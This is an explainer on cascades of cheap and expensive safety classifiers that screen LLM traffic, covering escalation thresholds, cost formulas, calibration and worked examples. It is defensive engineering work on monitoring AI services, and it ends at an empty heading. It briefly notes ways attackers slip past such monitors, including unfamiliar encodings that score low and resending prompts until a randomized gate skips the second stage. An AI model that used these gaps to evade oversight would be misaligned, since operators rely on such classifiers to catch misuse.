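# Confidence-based escalation in cascades of cheap and expensive safety classifiers

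## What is a cascade of safety classifiers, and why use one?

Companies that run services built on large language models, such as chatbots, usually also run a safety classifier. This program reads prompts, responses or both and flags harmful ones, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. The most capable safety classifiers are themselves language models, which makes them expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) says that checking every interaction with a second, comparably capable model could double the cost of the service.

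A cascade avoids most of that expense. A cheap classifier, the first stage, runs on all traffic. It sends some cases on, or escalates them, to a second stage, which is a more expensive model or a human reviewer, and decides the rest itself. The escalation rate is the share of all cases that are escalated. Passed traffic is the cases that the first stage allows without escalating. No later stage examines passed traffic, so a harmful exchange in it gets through no matter how good the second stage is.

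### From text to a score

Many safety classifiers are guard models: language models, or smaller text encoders, that developers have trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. A guard model built on a language model gives its verdict as a word. It takes in the conversation together with an instruction and computes a number, called a logit, for every word or word fragment that could come next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out how to get a probability from this. One keeps only the logits $z$ of the label words, and rescales their exponentials so that they sum to one:

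$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

If the logit for "unsafe" is 2 higher than the logit for "safe", the harm score is 0.88. The label words vary by model. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a model that outputs "Yes" for unsafe and "No" for safe.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) build a score another way. They mask words in the text and have their model, LLaDA-Guard, fill them in twice, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods. A probe is far smaller than any guard model. It reads internal activations that the main model has to compute anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe itself.

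Some guards score every token of a response while the main model is still writing it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes such a guard and explains that it needs a rule to turn per-token probabilities into a decision. A single threshold fires on isolated spikes, but a rule that waits for a long run of high scores can never fire on a harmful answer of three tokens. HaloGuard's rule therefore fires on either one very high score or two consecutive scores above a lower threshold.

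### Thresholds and errors

A threshold is the score above which the system acts. Wherever the operator sets it, some cases fall on the wrong side. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the miss rate is the share that it doesn't. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard offers a coarse version of this adjustment. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), its strict mode counts "controversial" cases as unsafe and its loose mode counts them as safe.

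Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has 99% precision on a benchmark where half the cases are harmful. On traffic where one exchange in a thousand is harmful, its precision falls to 8%, and about eleven of every twelve flags are on harmless users. Benchmark precision is therefore a poor guide to precision on live traffic. Operators often do not know their base rate, which is one reason Lek and colleagues tested every guard model at a threshold of 0.5 instead of tuning it.

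Ranking quality and calibration are easy to confuse, but a classifier can have one without the other. Ranking quality is how well the scores place harmful cases above harmless ones, whatever the numbers are. Calibration is how well the scores, read as probabilities, match observed frequencies. If a classifier is calibrated, 80% of the cases that score 0.8 are harmful. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, Lek and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard ranked cases better than LLaDA-Guard (89.8 against 84.5 for the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages over all thresholds). But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, Qwen3Guard had the lower F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (68.9 against 77.6). Presumably 0.5 was the wrong threshold for Qwen3Guard.

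The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Liu and colleagues measured nine open guard models this way in 2024. Every model's average error was at least 10%, and the models were typically overconfident. The researchers excluded commercial moderation services because their scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

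LLaDA-Guard's conversion from score to probability assumes that safe and unsafe text are equally common, so a text that fits both labels equally well gets a 50% probability of being harmful. If the base rate is one harmful exchange in a thousand, Bayes' rule gives the same text a 0.1% probability.

### One-sided and two-sided gates

The gate is the rule that decides which cases go to the second stage. A one-sided gate has one threshold: the first stage allows everything below it and escalates everything above it, so it never blocks anything by itself. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a one-sided gate and gives the main argument for it. A flagged exchange goes to a better classifier rather than straight to a refusal, so the first stage can have a high false positive rate without frustrating users.

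A two-sided gate has two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. The first stage allows cases that score at or below $\tau_1$, blocks those that score at or above $\tau_2$, and escalates the rest. Kramár and colleagues define their cascade this way, and also try a simpler version in which the escalation band extends equally far on both sides of a single decision threshold. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) centres such a band on 0.5. Its probe adds more compute-intensive terms only while the estimated probability lies between $\tau$ and $1-\tau$.

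Symmetric escalation bands can work badly when the decision threshold is low. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports a toxicity classifier with a threshold of 0.15. A margin of 0.05 escalates scores from 0.10 to 0.20, which is a sensible range of borderline cases. A margin of 0.15 escalates everything from 0 to 0.30, so the classifier can no longer allow anything on its own. Most samples then went on to the last stage, and latency rose from about 59 to 75 milliseconds.

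A two-sided gate blocks a harmless case if its first-stage score is very high, without sending it to the second stage. But it also lets the first stage block harmful cases that the second stage would have cleared by mistake. A one-sided gate cannot do that, since both stages have to flag a case before the system blocks it. How operators set the thresholds for either gate depends on how serious they consider each kind of error.

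### The face detector of 2001

The design became well known through image recognition. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, built a face detector that had to examine windows of every size and position in a picture, and it ran at 15 frames per second on a 700 MHz Pentium III. Their companion paper, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, reports that a typical image has about 50,000 such windows and at most a few dozen faces.

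They saw that a very simple classifier may be unable to reach a low overall error rate, yet can still catch nearly every face if it is allowed to mistake many non-faces for faces. Their first stage used two features of the image and took about 60 processor instructions. They lowered its threshold until it kept 100% of the faces in a validation set, at a false positive rate of 40%. It therefore rejected 60% of the non-faces with very little computation.

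The full detector stopped processing a window as soon as any of its 38 stages rejected it, so each stage acted as a one-sided gate. On a test set with 507 faces among 75 million windows, the detector evaluated an average of 10 of its more than 6,000 features per window. Viola and Jones mention an earlier detector by Rowley and colleagues that used the same general idea, with a fast network screening images for a slower one.

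Most exchanges that a safety classifier checks are harmless, just as most windows that a face detector checks contain no face. But unlike faces, people who want harmful output can adapt by searching for prompts that the first stage allows.

### Ensembles and routers

Ensembles and routers also use several models, and their names get mixed up with cascades. An ensemble runs every model on every case and merges the answers. It may be more accurate than any one of its members, but it saves no computation, so Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026) leave ensembles out of their review of selective computation, *Not Every Input Needs Everything*. A router makes a single decision from the query, picking one model before any of the candidates has run. A cascade tries the smaller model first and escalates if the result is not good enough. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) draw this distinction between routers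 and cascades in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*.

The two designs also differ in cost, because the operator of a router pays for the router and one model per case, while the operator of a cascade pays for both models on every escalated case. Papers may use the word "cascade" for either design. *False Floors* (2026) uses it for a scheme that sends each request either to a cheap model or to a safer one, and states that its cost figures cover one model per request, not both.

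Real systems combine these arrangements. For example, the second stage of Anthropic's cascade is an ensemble of a probe and a separate classifier.

### What a cascade costs

Every case incurs the cost of the first stage, and escalated cases incur the cost of the second stage on top:

$$\text{cost per case} = \text{first-stage cost} + \text{escalation rate} \times \text{second-stage cost}$$

*Conformal Cascade* (2026) states this as a theorem for cascades of two language models and gives an example. If the cheap model costs 1 unit per case, the strong model costs 2.7, and the cheap model settles 80% of cases, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 2.7 = 1.54. That is 43% less than running the strong model on every case.

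The formula also shows that a cascade is cheaper than the second stage alone only if the escalation rate is below one minus the ratio of the first-stage cost to the second-stage cost. This limit is 63% with costs of 1 and 2.7, and 98% if the second stage is fifty times as expensive as the first. *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (2024) discusses a design in which the first stage is a group of $k$ models that vote. If these models are not much cheaper than the large model and most cases are hard, the cascade can cost up to $k+1$ times as much as the large model alone.

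A cascade's cost rises linearly with its escalation rate. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) explains that its error rate, however, depends on which cases it escalates. Escalation helps to the extent that it picks out cases that the small model gets wrong and the large model gets right. Two cascades with the same escalation rate, and so the same cost, can therefore miss quite different amounts of harm.

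### A worked example

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful, and uses a one-sided gate. The first stage escalates 50,000 exchanges, including 950 of the harmful ones. This 5% escalation rate is realistic, since *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports about 5.5% for the first stage of Anthropic's production system. The second stage catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives, wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, and costs 50 times as much per exchange as the first stage.

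Of the 950 escalated harmful exchanges, the second stage catches 855 and misses 95. Another 50 harmful exchanges never reached it, so the cascade misses 145 in all. The second stage also wrongly blocks 1% of the 49,050 harmless exchanges escalated to it, or about 491. The cascade uses an average of 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 units per exchange, which is 7% of the 50 units needed to run the second stage on every exchange.

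| Set-up | Harm caught | Harm missed | False blocks | Precision | Cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone, blocking all it flags | 950 | 50 | 49,050 | 1.9% | 1 |
| Second stage alone, on all traffic | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 50 |
| Cascade | 855 | 145 | about 491 | 64% | 3.5 |

Compared with the second stage alone, the cascade misses 45 more harmful exchanges but wrongly blocks about 9,500 fewer harmless users. The operator can catch some of those 45 by lowering the second stage's threshold, at the expense of blocking more harmless users. Even a perfect second stage could catch no more than 950 harmful exchanges, because the first stage passes only that many to it. A two-sided gate, which also lets the first stage block exchanges itself, would hardly reduce the second stage's workload here. Even if the first stage blocked all 950 harmful exchanges, the second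 stage would still have to check 49,050 harmless ones.

All of this makes the doubtful assumption that the second stage has the same error rates on escalated cases as on all traffic. Viola and Jones noted that the examples that reach later stages are harder than typical ones, which gives those stages higher false positive rates at a given detection rate. The same should hold for text. For example, both stages could easily flag "how to kill a mosquito", which Lek and colleagues cite as a harmless prompt with an unsafe-looking cue.

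This affects the example's estimate of false blocks much more than its estimate of harm caught. Suppose that the second stage would give each exchange the same verdict in either set-up. The cascade then blocks exactly those cases that both stages flag. It catches at least 850 harmful exchanges, if the two stages miss entirely different cases, and at most 900, if the first stage misses only harm that the second stage would also have missed. The number of false blocks could be anything from 0 to 9,990. The figure of 491 assumes that the two stages err independently. If the second stage had a false positive rate of 10% on the escalated harmless cases, there would be about 4,900 false blocks. The estimate of false blocks is therefore of little use until the operator has tested the second stage on cases that the first stage actually escalated.

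## Which cases should be escalated, and at what scores?

The usual answer is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which studied classifiers that may decline to give a verdict. Suppose a wrong verdict carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of $c$. If a case is harmful with probability $p$, then "harmless" is wrong with probability $p$ and "harmful" is wrong with probability $1-p$. Chow's rule picks the verdict that is more likely to be right, but declines if that verdict is wrong with a probability above $c$. If $c$ is 0.1, the classifier declines every case where $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.9. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) assumes that $c$ is below one half. Above that, a classifier with two possible verdicts would never decline, because the more likely verdict is wrong at most half the time.

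In this form, the rule makes two assumptions that fail for a safety cascade. It treats both kinds of error as equally bad, although helping someone plan an attack is usually worse than refusing a harmless question. It also assigns a fixed penalty to declining, but declining in a cascade means escalating to a second stage that makes mistakes of its own, so the expected penalty depends on how likely the case is to be harmful.

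### Deriving the two thresholds

Let $M$ be the cost of a miss, $F$ the cost of a false block, and $k$ the price of one second-stage check. Let $m$ and $f$ be the second stage's miss rate and false positive rate. If the first stage is calibrated, so that $p$ really is the probability of harm, the three possible actions have these expected costs:

$$\text{allow: } pM \qquad\quad \text{block: } (1-p)F \qquad\quad \text{escalate: } k + p\,m\,M + (1-p)\,f\,F$$

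The operator should take whichever action is cheapest. Each cost is a straight line in $p$. Allowing is free at $p=0$ and gets expensive quickly, while blocking is free at $p=1$. Escalating is never free, but it can be the cheapest action in between. Setting the cost of allowing equal to the cost of escalating gives the lower threshold, and setting the cost of blocking equal to the cost of escalating gives the upper one:

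$$p_{\text{lower}} = \frac{k + fF}{(1-m)M + fF} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{upper}} = \frac{(1-f)F - k}{(1-f)F + mM}$$

Chow's rule is the special case in which both types of error have a loss of 1 and the second stage is always correct. The thresholds are then $k$ and $1-k$.

With $M=100$, $F=1$, $k=0.01$, $m=0.1$ and $f=0.02$, for example, a miss is as bad as a hundred false blocks, and a false block is as bad as a hundred second-stage checks. The lower threshold is 0.03/90.02, or about 0.0003, and the upper threshold is 0.97/10.98, or about 0.088. The operator should allow an exchange if fewer than about one in 3,000 similar exchanges are harmful, block it if more than about one in eleven are, and escalate it otherwise.

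An exchange should be escalated only if the second stage's verdict could change what the operator does. Without a second stage, the operator should block whenever $p$ exceeds $F/(F+M)$, which is 0.99% here. Suppose the second stage examines an exchange with a 10% probability of harm and clears it. The second stage clears 98% of harmless exchanges but also 10% of harmful ones, so by Bayes' rule the probability falls only to 1.1%, and the operator should still block. The operator should therefore block such an exchange without checking it further, even though it is 90% likely to be harmless. Similarly, if the second stage flags an exchange with $p = 0.0002$, the probability rises only to 0.9%, so the operator should still allow it. In this example, even a free second stage is useful only when $p$ is between 0.0002 and 0.089. The price $k$ narrows this band a little from both sides.

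Doctors have used the same two thresholds for decades to decide when to order a test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, called them the "testing" threshold and the "test-treatment" threshold. A doctor should withhold treatment below the first, test between the two, and treat without testing above the second. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes this as splitting the old treatment threshold in two, just as the 0.99% threshold was split above. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give formulas that match the two above when "treat" is replaced with "block" and "disease" with "harm".

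Böttcher and Felder also show that a test is worth most exactly at the old treatment threshold. In the notation used here, its value at that point is

$$(1-m-f)\,\frac{MF}{M+F} - k$$

If this is negative, the operator should never escalate. In the example, that happens when escalation costs more than 0.87, or 87% of the cost of a false block. A call to a language model will rarely cost that much, but a careful human review might.

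The thresholds react very differently to the five numbers. Each row below changes one number and leaves the others as in the example.

| Change | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00033 | 0.088 |
| Second stage costs ten times as much ($k=0.1$) | 0.0013 | 0.080 |
| Second stage flags 10% of harmless cases ($f=0.1$) | 0.0012 | 0.082 |
| Second stage misses 1% of harm ($m=0.01$) | 0.00030 | 0.49 |
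| Second stage misses 30% of harm ($m=0.3$) | 0.00043 | 0.031 |
| A miss costs ten times as much ($M=1000$) | 0.000033 | 0.0096 |
| A miss costs the same as a false block ($M=1$) | 0.033 | 0.90 |

The second stage's price and false positive rate mostly affect the lower threshold, because nearly every case escalated near it is harmless. Its miss rate mostly affects the upper threshold, since the danger in escalating a very suspicious case is that the second stage will wrongly clear it.

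The formulas treat $m$ and $f$ as constants, but a real second stage makes more errors on some cases than on others. Each threshold is the score at which two actions have the same expected loss, so it should be set using the error rates on cases near that score. For the upper threshold, the operator needs to know how often the second stage misses harmful cases that the first stage scored high. If those cases are mostly blatant requests that the second stage rarely misses, the upper threshold should be well above 0.088.

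### Why "uncertain" need not mean "near 0.5"

Most general-purpose cascades escalate cases in which the first stage has low confidence. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, name two popular measures of confidence: the probability of the likeliest class, and the entropy of the predicted probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. With two classes it is

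$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit at $p=0.5$ and 0 bits at $p=0$ and $p=1$. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, include an entropy rule among the baselines for their own method of choosing between a small and a large guard model. Their baseline uses the large model whenever the small model's entropy exceeds 0.5 bits.

That cutoff corresponds to probabilities between about 0.11 and 0.89. In the example above, the operator should escalate cases between 0.0003 and 0.088 and block anything higher, so the entropy rule would escalate only cases that the operator should block.

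The entropy rule can raise the expected loss about tenfold. At $p=0.05$, the expected loss is 5 for allowing, 0.95 for blocking, and 0.53 for escalating, yet the rule allows the case if the small model's decision threshold is 0.5. At $p=0.5$, the expected loss is 0.5 for blocking and 5.02 for escalating, yet the rule escalates. Lowering the small model's decision threshold to 0.01 would reduce the loss in the first case, but the cascade would then absurdly block a case with a 5% probability of harm outright and escalate one with a 50% probability.

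Changing the entropy cutoff doesn't help either. Entropy is the same for $p$ and $1-p$, so any cutoff low enough to escalate a score of 0.0003 also escalates every score from there up to 0.9997. With two classes, the probability of the more likely class has the same symmetry, and so does the distance from 0.5.

Entropy measures uncertainty about whether a case is harmful, which is greatest at a probability of 0.5, but escalation should depend on uncertainty about whether to block the case. If a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false block, the operator should clearly block a case that is as likely to be harmful as not. The hard decisions are near 0.01, where allowing and blocking are about equally bad in expectation.

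The entropy rule suits some situations. If both kinds of error have a loss of 1 and the second stage errs at the same rate $e$ on harmful and harmless cases, the formulas give a symmetric band from $k+e$ to $1-k-e$. A cutoff of 0.5 bits is then right if $k+e$ is about 0.11, for example if the second stage is wrong 10% of the time and the loss from a check is 1% of the loss from an error. These assumptions could fit a benchmark that counts all errors alike, but they are a poor fit for a service that screens for rare and serious misuse.

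Another kind of uncertainty may not show in $p$ at all. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the model can't tell the classes apart, from novel ones, which are unlike its training data. A standard classifier learns to separate the classes, not how common an input is, so it can give a novel input an extreme score. A harmful request in an unfamiliar encoding might score 0.0001, and any threshold on $p$ that escalated it would also escalate a great deal of ordinary traffic. The paper describes a separate filter for novel cases, an outlier detector that compares each input with the training data. A cascade could use one to escalate unfamiliar inputs whatever their score.

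### When one threshold is enough

The upper threshold reaches 1 only if the second stage is free and never misses anything harmful. Otherwise, the operator should block immediately when the probability of harm is above some level. But if the first stage never produces scores above that level, blocking there is never worth the false positives, and a one-sided gate is the right choice.

This happens easily when harm is rare. Suppose the first stage is the classifier from the previous section that had a precision of about 8% on traffic with one harmful exchange in a thousand, and that it only answers yes or no. An exchange it flags has an 8.3% probability of being harmful, just below the upper threshold of 8.8%. An exchange it doesn't flag has a probability of about 0.01%, below the lower threshold of 0.03%. The operator should therefore escalate everything the first stage flags and allow the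 rest, which is a one-sided gate. If the first stage gave finer scores, blocking outright would make sense only for exchanges whose odds of being harmful were at least about 97 times the usual odds.

A one-sided gate is also close to optimal if the second stage rarely misses harm in high-scoring cases, or if false blocks are worse than misses. For example, with $M=1$ and $F=100$, the upper threshold is 0.999. A service that screens for mildly rude language might weigh the two errors this way.

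Böttcher and Felder discuss pairs of medical tests that must both be positive before anyone acts, like the two stages of a one-sided gate. They point out that the order of the tests affects only the cost. In the previous section's worked example, running the expensive classifier first and using the cheap one to confirm its flags would block the same exchanges, but at about 50 units per exchange instead of 3.5. Böttcher and Felder also consider acting when either test is positive. A cascade that worked this way would block whatever the first stage flags and escalate everything else, which on mostly harmless traffic is nearly every exchange.

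### Sweeping thresholds on labelled data

Operators can look up the price of a second-stage check, but few could say how many false blocks are as bad as one miss. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) notes that the penalty for declining to decide a case is hard to set when it is in different units from the penalty for an error. The paper compares three formulations of the problem. The first assigns a penalty to declining, the second caps the error rate and decides as many cases as possible, and the third fixes the share of cases to decide and makes as few errors as possible. The paper proves that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which declines the cases with the highest expected loss. An operator who doesn't know the penalties can therefore use the same kind of rule, but has to find the threshold differently.

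The most direct method is to try many pairs of thresholds on labelled validation data. The operator runs both stages on every validation case, including cases that the gate would not escalate. After that, testing another pair takes only counting. For each pair, one can work out the cascade's average cost on live traffic, where $\pi$ is the base rate:

$$\pi M \times \text{miss rate} + (1-\pi) F \times \text{false positive rate} + k \times \text{escalation rate}$$

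Validation sets usually contain far more harm than live traffic, so the base rate has to appear explicitly and the escalation rate should be measured on live traffic.

Kramár and colleagues choose thresholds by this kind of weighted error. Their loss gives a weight of 50 to the false positive rate on ordinary prompts and 5 to the miss rate on cyberattack prompts. The false positive rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks gets a weight of only 2, since they consider an occasional false block there acceptable. Because the weights apply to rates and harmless traffic is much more common than harmful traffic, one miss can count for more than one false block on an ordinary prompt, even though the false positive rate has ten times the weight. If one exchange in a thousand is harmful, these weights count one miss as about a hundred false blocks. If one in ten thousand is harmful,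 they count it as about a thousand. An operator who picks weights without considering the base rate is still setting this trade-off, but unintentionally.

A sweep measures the errors that each threshold produces, so it doesn't need calibrated scores, but it does need many labels. Kramár and colleagues used a validation set of 8,283 ordinary prompts and 483 short attack prompts, so a single attack prompt shifts the measured miss rate by 0.2 percentage points. Checking a lower threshold of 0.0003 on live traffic would be much harder, because reviewers would have to label about 3,000 exchanges near that score to find a single harmful one. Operators can instead add known attacks to the validation set, but the result then depends on how closely those attacks resemble the real ones.

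### Fixing an escalation budget

With a one-sided gate, an operator can set the threshold knowing only how many cases the second stage can handle. To escalate 5% of traffic, the operator scores a sample of recent exchanges and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores. This requires no labels or calibration because only the order of the scores matters. With a sample of 10,000 exchanges, the escalation rate should be within about 0.4 percentage points of the target.

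With a two-sided gate, many different pairs of thresholds would escalate 5% of traffic, so the operator needs a way to choose between them. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, any limit on the escalation rate is equivalent to some fixed penalty per escalation. With calibrated scores and an estimate of $M/F$, the operator can therefore raise the penalty $k$ in the two threshold formulas until only 5% of traffic falls between the thresholds. In the running example, a penalty of 0.5 narrows the band to scores between 0.006 and 0.044. Raising the penalty further narrows the band toward 0.01, the score at which a second opinion is most valuable.

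An escalation budget can conflict with safety when traffic changes. If an operator resets the threshold to the 95th percentile of scores every day, and the number of attacks triples one day, high-scoring attacks can raise the threshold. The first stage then allows some exchanges that it would have escalated the day before. Keeping the threshold fixed avoids this, but the second stage then has to handle the extra cases. The share of cases escalated also matters when comparing gates. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that it is unfair to compare systems that decline different shares of cases by their accuracy on the cases they decide, since a classifier can raise this accuracy simply by declining more.

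A budget is also hard to meet exactly when many cases have the same score. Suppose a guard model has three labels and the budget is 5%. If it labels 2% of traffic "unsafe" and 6% "controversial", escalating only the unsafe cases uses less than half the budget, while adding all the controversial ones exceeds it. Franc and colleagues prove that choosing at random among tied cases at the boundary is optimal. Here the gate would escalate every unsafe case and a random half of the controversial ones. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) reaches the same conclusion for two-class classifiers, whatever the distribution of the data.

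### Randomising between two pairs of thresholds

Randomizing can also help when there are no ties. A sweep over a finite validation set gives a finite number of points, each with an escalation rate and an error. Suppose one pair of thresholds escalates 2% of cases, another escalates 4%, and no pair in between is any good. An operator who can escalate 3% can toss a fair coin for each case to choose between the pairs. On average, the escalation rate and the error are then halfway between those of the two pairs. A biased coin can reach any other point on the line between them. The best results available this way form the lower convex hull of the points, which is the shape of a string pulled tight underneath them.

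Kramár and colleagues describe a fast way to find this hull, and credit language models with suggesting the core of the method. Trying every pair of thresholds on a validation set the size of theirs would mean about 38 million checks. Their method instead sorts the cases by first-stage score and starts from a policy that escalates everything. It then removes cases from the second stage, working inward from both ends, so that the first stage allows the lowest-scoring cases and blocks the highest-scoring ones.

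The method works because the two ends of the score range don't affect each other until they meet. For the low end, it computes the cumulative change in total error as the first stage allows one case, two cases, and so on. For the high end, it does the same for blocking. This gives two curves of added error against second-stage calls saved. The method then takes the lower convex hull of each curve, which consists of straight segments whose slopes are the added error per call saved. Merging the segments from both hulls in order of slope, lowest first, gives the best trade-off for the whole cascade.

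In a made-up example, ten cases are ranked by first-stage score, and the loss is 10 for a miss and 1 for a false block. The second stage makes two mistakes: it flags case 2, which is harmless, and misses case 10, which is harmful.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | safe | safe | safe | safe | harm | safe | harm | safe | harm | harm |
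| Second stage | safe | harm | safe | safe | harm | safe | harm | safe | harm | safe |

Escalating every case takes ten calls and has an error cost of 11. The best first change is to let the first stage block case 10, which saves a call and removes a miss, reducing the error cost to 1. Next, letting the first stage allow cases 1 and 2 corrects the false block and reduces the error cost to 0. Allowing cases 3 and 4 and blocking case 9 saves three more calls without adding any error. The cascade now escalates only cases 5 to 8 and makes no mistakes, although the second stage on its own would make two.

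Using fewer than four calls adds errors. If the first stage also blocks cases 7 and 8, the cascade needs only two calls, but it blocks case 8 by mistake and the error cost is 1. If the budget is three calls, no single pair of thresholds that uses all three has an error cost below 1. Choosing between the four-call and two-call policies by a fair coin toss uses three calls on average and has an average error cost of 0.5.

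An operator who wants the fewest errors and has no budget to meet doesn't need to randomise. The lowest point of a convex hull is always at a corner, and each corner is a single pair of thresholds. Kramár and colleagues use this argument to justify fixed thresholds for their lowest-error cascade. They also avoid randomising for security, because an attacker can resend the same request until it gets through by chance. If the gate escalates a given prompt only half the time, an attacker who sends it four times has a 94% chance of skipping the second stage at least once.

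## What does poor calibration of the first stage do to cost and errors?

The threshold formulas above treat the first stage's score as the true probability of harm, but real scores are often wrong. An operator can correct for this by moving the thresholds if the classifier still ranks cases correctly, but needs a better classifier if the ranking is wrong too.

### Rescaling the scores

The usual repair for overconfident scores is temperature scaling. It divides the logits by a constant $T$ before turning them into a probability:

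$$p_T(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. Developers pick the $T$ that best fits a labelled validation set. Whatever value they pick, the cases stay in the same order when ranked by score.

Any gate on the old scores therefore has a matching gate on the new scores that escalates exactly the same cases. In the running example, the thresholds were 0.00033 and 0.088. With $T=2$, thresholds of 0.018 and 0.24 give the same escalation rate, misses and false blocks. After rescaling, the operator can reach exactly the same combinations of cost and error as before. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) makes the same point about recall at a fixed false positive rate.

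If the operator rescales the scores but keeps the same thresholds, the lower threshold of 0.00033 now corresponds to an original score of about one in nine million, and the upper threshold to an original score of 0.0093. If the original scores were calibrated, the cascade now escalates much of the traffic that it should allow. It also blocks traffic once the probability of harm reaches one in 107, instead of one in eleven.

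Correcting for the base rate also rescales the scores without changing their order. Suppose a developer calibrates a guard model on data that is half harmful, and an operator runs it on traffic where one exchange in a thousand is harmful. If harmful exchanges look the same in both datasets, and so do harmless ones, the operator gets the live probability by dividing the odds by 999. Thresholds of 0.00033 and 0.088 on the live probabilities are then equivalent to 0.25 and 0.99 on the guard's own scores, so even a threshold as small as 0.00033 escalates only exchanges that the guard scores above 0.25.

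Calibration matters most when the thresholds come from a formula or a convention rather than from a sweep or an escalation budget. One example is the entropy rule with a cutoff of 0.5 bits. Lee and colleagues also tested this rule on recalibrated scores.

### What each kind of error costs

In the running example, a miss costs 100, a false block costs 1 and a second-stage check costs 0.01. The second stage misses 10% of harmful cases and flags 2% of harmless ones.

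Suppose an overconfident first stage gives 100,000 cases a score of 0.0002, but 0.5% of them are harmful. The score is below the lower threshold, so the gate allows them all, and the 500 misses cost 50,000. Escalating them would have cost 7,990: 1,000 for the checks, 5,000 for the 50 harmful cases that the second stage would miss, and 1,990 for false blocks.

Now suppose the first stage is underconfident and gives another 100,000 cases a score of 0.002, when only five are harmful. The gate escalates them all at a cost of about 3,050, nearly all of it for checks and false blocks. Allowing them all would have cost 500.

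| Score | True rate of harm | What the gate does | Cost if allowed | Cost if escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.005 | allows | 50,000 | 7,990 |
| 0.002 | 0.00005 | escalates | 500 | 3,050 |

With these costs, overconfidence is much more dangerous than underconfidence. An unnecessary escalation wastes at most 0.03 per case (the price of the check plus the expected cost of a false block), while wrongly allowing a case can waste up to about 90. An operator who doubts the first stage's calibration should therefore lean toward a lower threshold, as long as the second stage can handle the extra traffic.

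Comparisons that count only the cases the first stage decides, which Hendrickx and colleagues warn against, make the cost of unnecessary escalation easy to overlook. *UniGuard* (2026), for example, tuned a guard model on development data so that it decided at least 80% of cases and deferred the rest to a person or a stronger model. A version trained without the paper's calibration method had a high F1 score on the cases it decided, but it decided a much smaller share of the test cases.

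If a single first stage made both of the errors in the table, it would also rank the two groups wrongly, giving the more dangerous group the lower score. The gate's total cost would be 53,050. Lowering the threshold until the gate escalates both groups would cut this by 42,010, to 11,040. Cutting the last 2,550 to reach the ideal of 8,490 would take a classifier with better ranking, because no threshold can escalate the group that scored 0.0002 while allowing the group that scored 0.002.

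### Why expected calibration error can look good

The overconfident group has an average score of 0.0002 and a true rate of 0.005, so its expected calibration error is only 0.48%, but that was enough to make the example above six times as expensive as it should have been. An error of 0.48% would be very low for a guard model. In 2024, Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard had the lowest average error for classifying prompts, at 14.4%. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, its error was 34.9%, even though its F1 score was 92.8%. More recent figures are lower. Lek and colleagues report an average of 8.75% for LLaDA-Guard, and *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports 4.3% for a guard that outputs only a label, or 1.5% after temperature scaling.

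Binning is part of the problem, because ten equal bins put all scores from 0 to 0.1 together. In the running example, that bin contains both thresholds, so it averages cases that the operator should allow, escalate and block. Errors in opposite directions within a bin also cancel out. If the two groups in the table share a bin, the average score is 0.0011 and the true rate is 0.0025, so the measured error falls to 0.14%, which is lower than for either group alone.

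Lek and colleagues also report an overconfident error rate, the share of benchmark cases that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard did badly on this measure despite its good ranking. The measure can reveal confident misses on a benchmark with many harmful cases, but it would be nearly useless on live traffic. If one exchange in a thousand is harmful, a classifier that confidently missed every attack would have a rate of only 0.1%. To check whether a threshold is well placed, the operator has to compare scores with observed harm in a narrow range around the threshold.

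### A pipeline that runs mostly on CPUs

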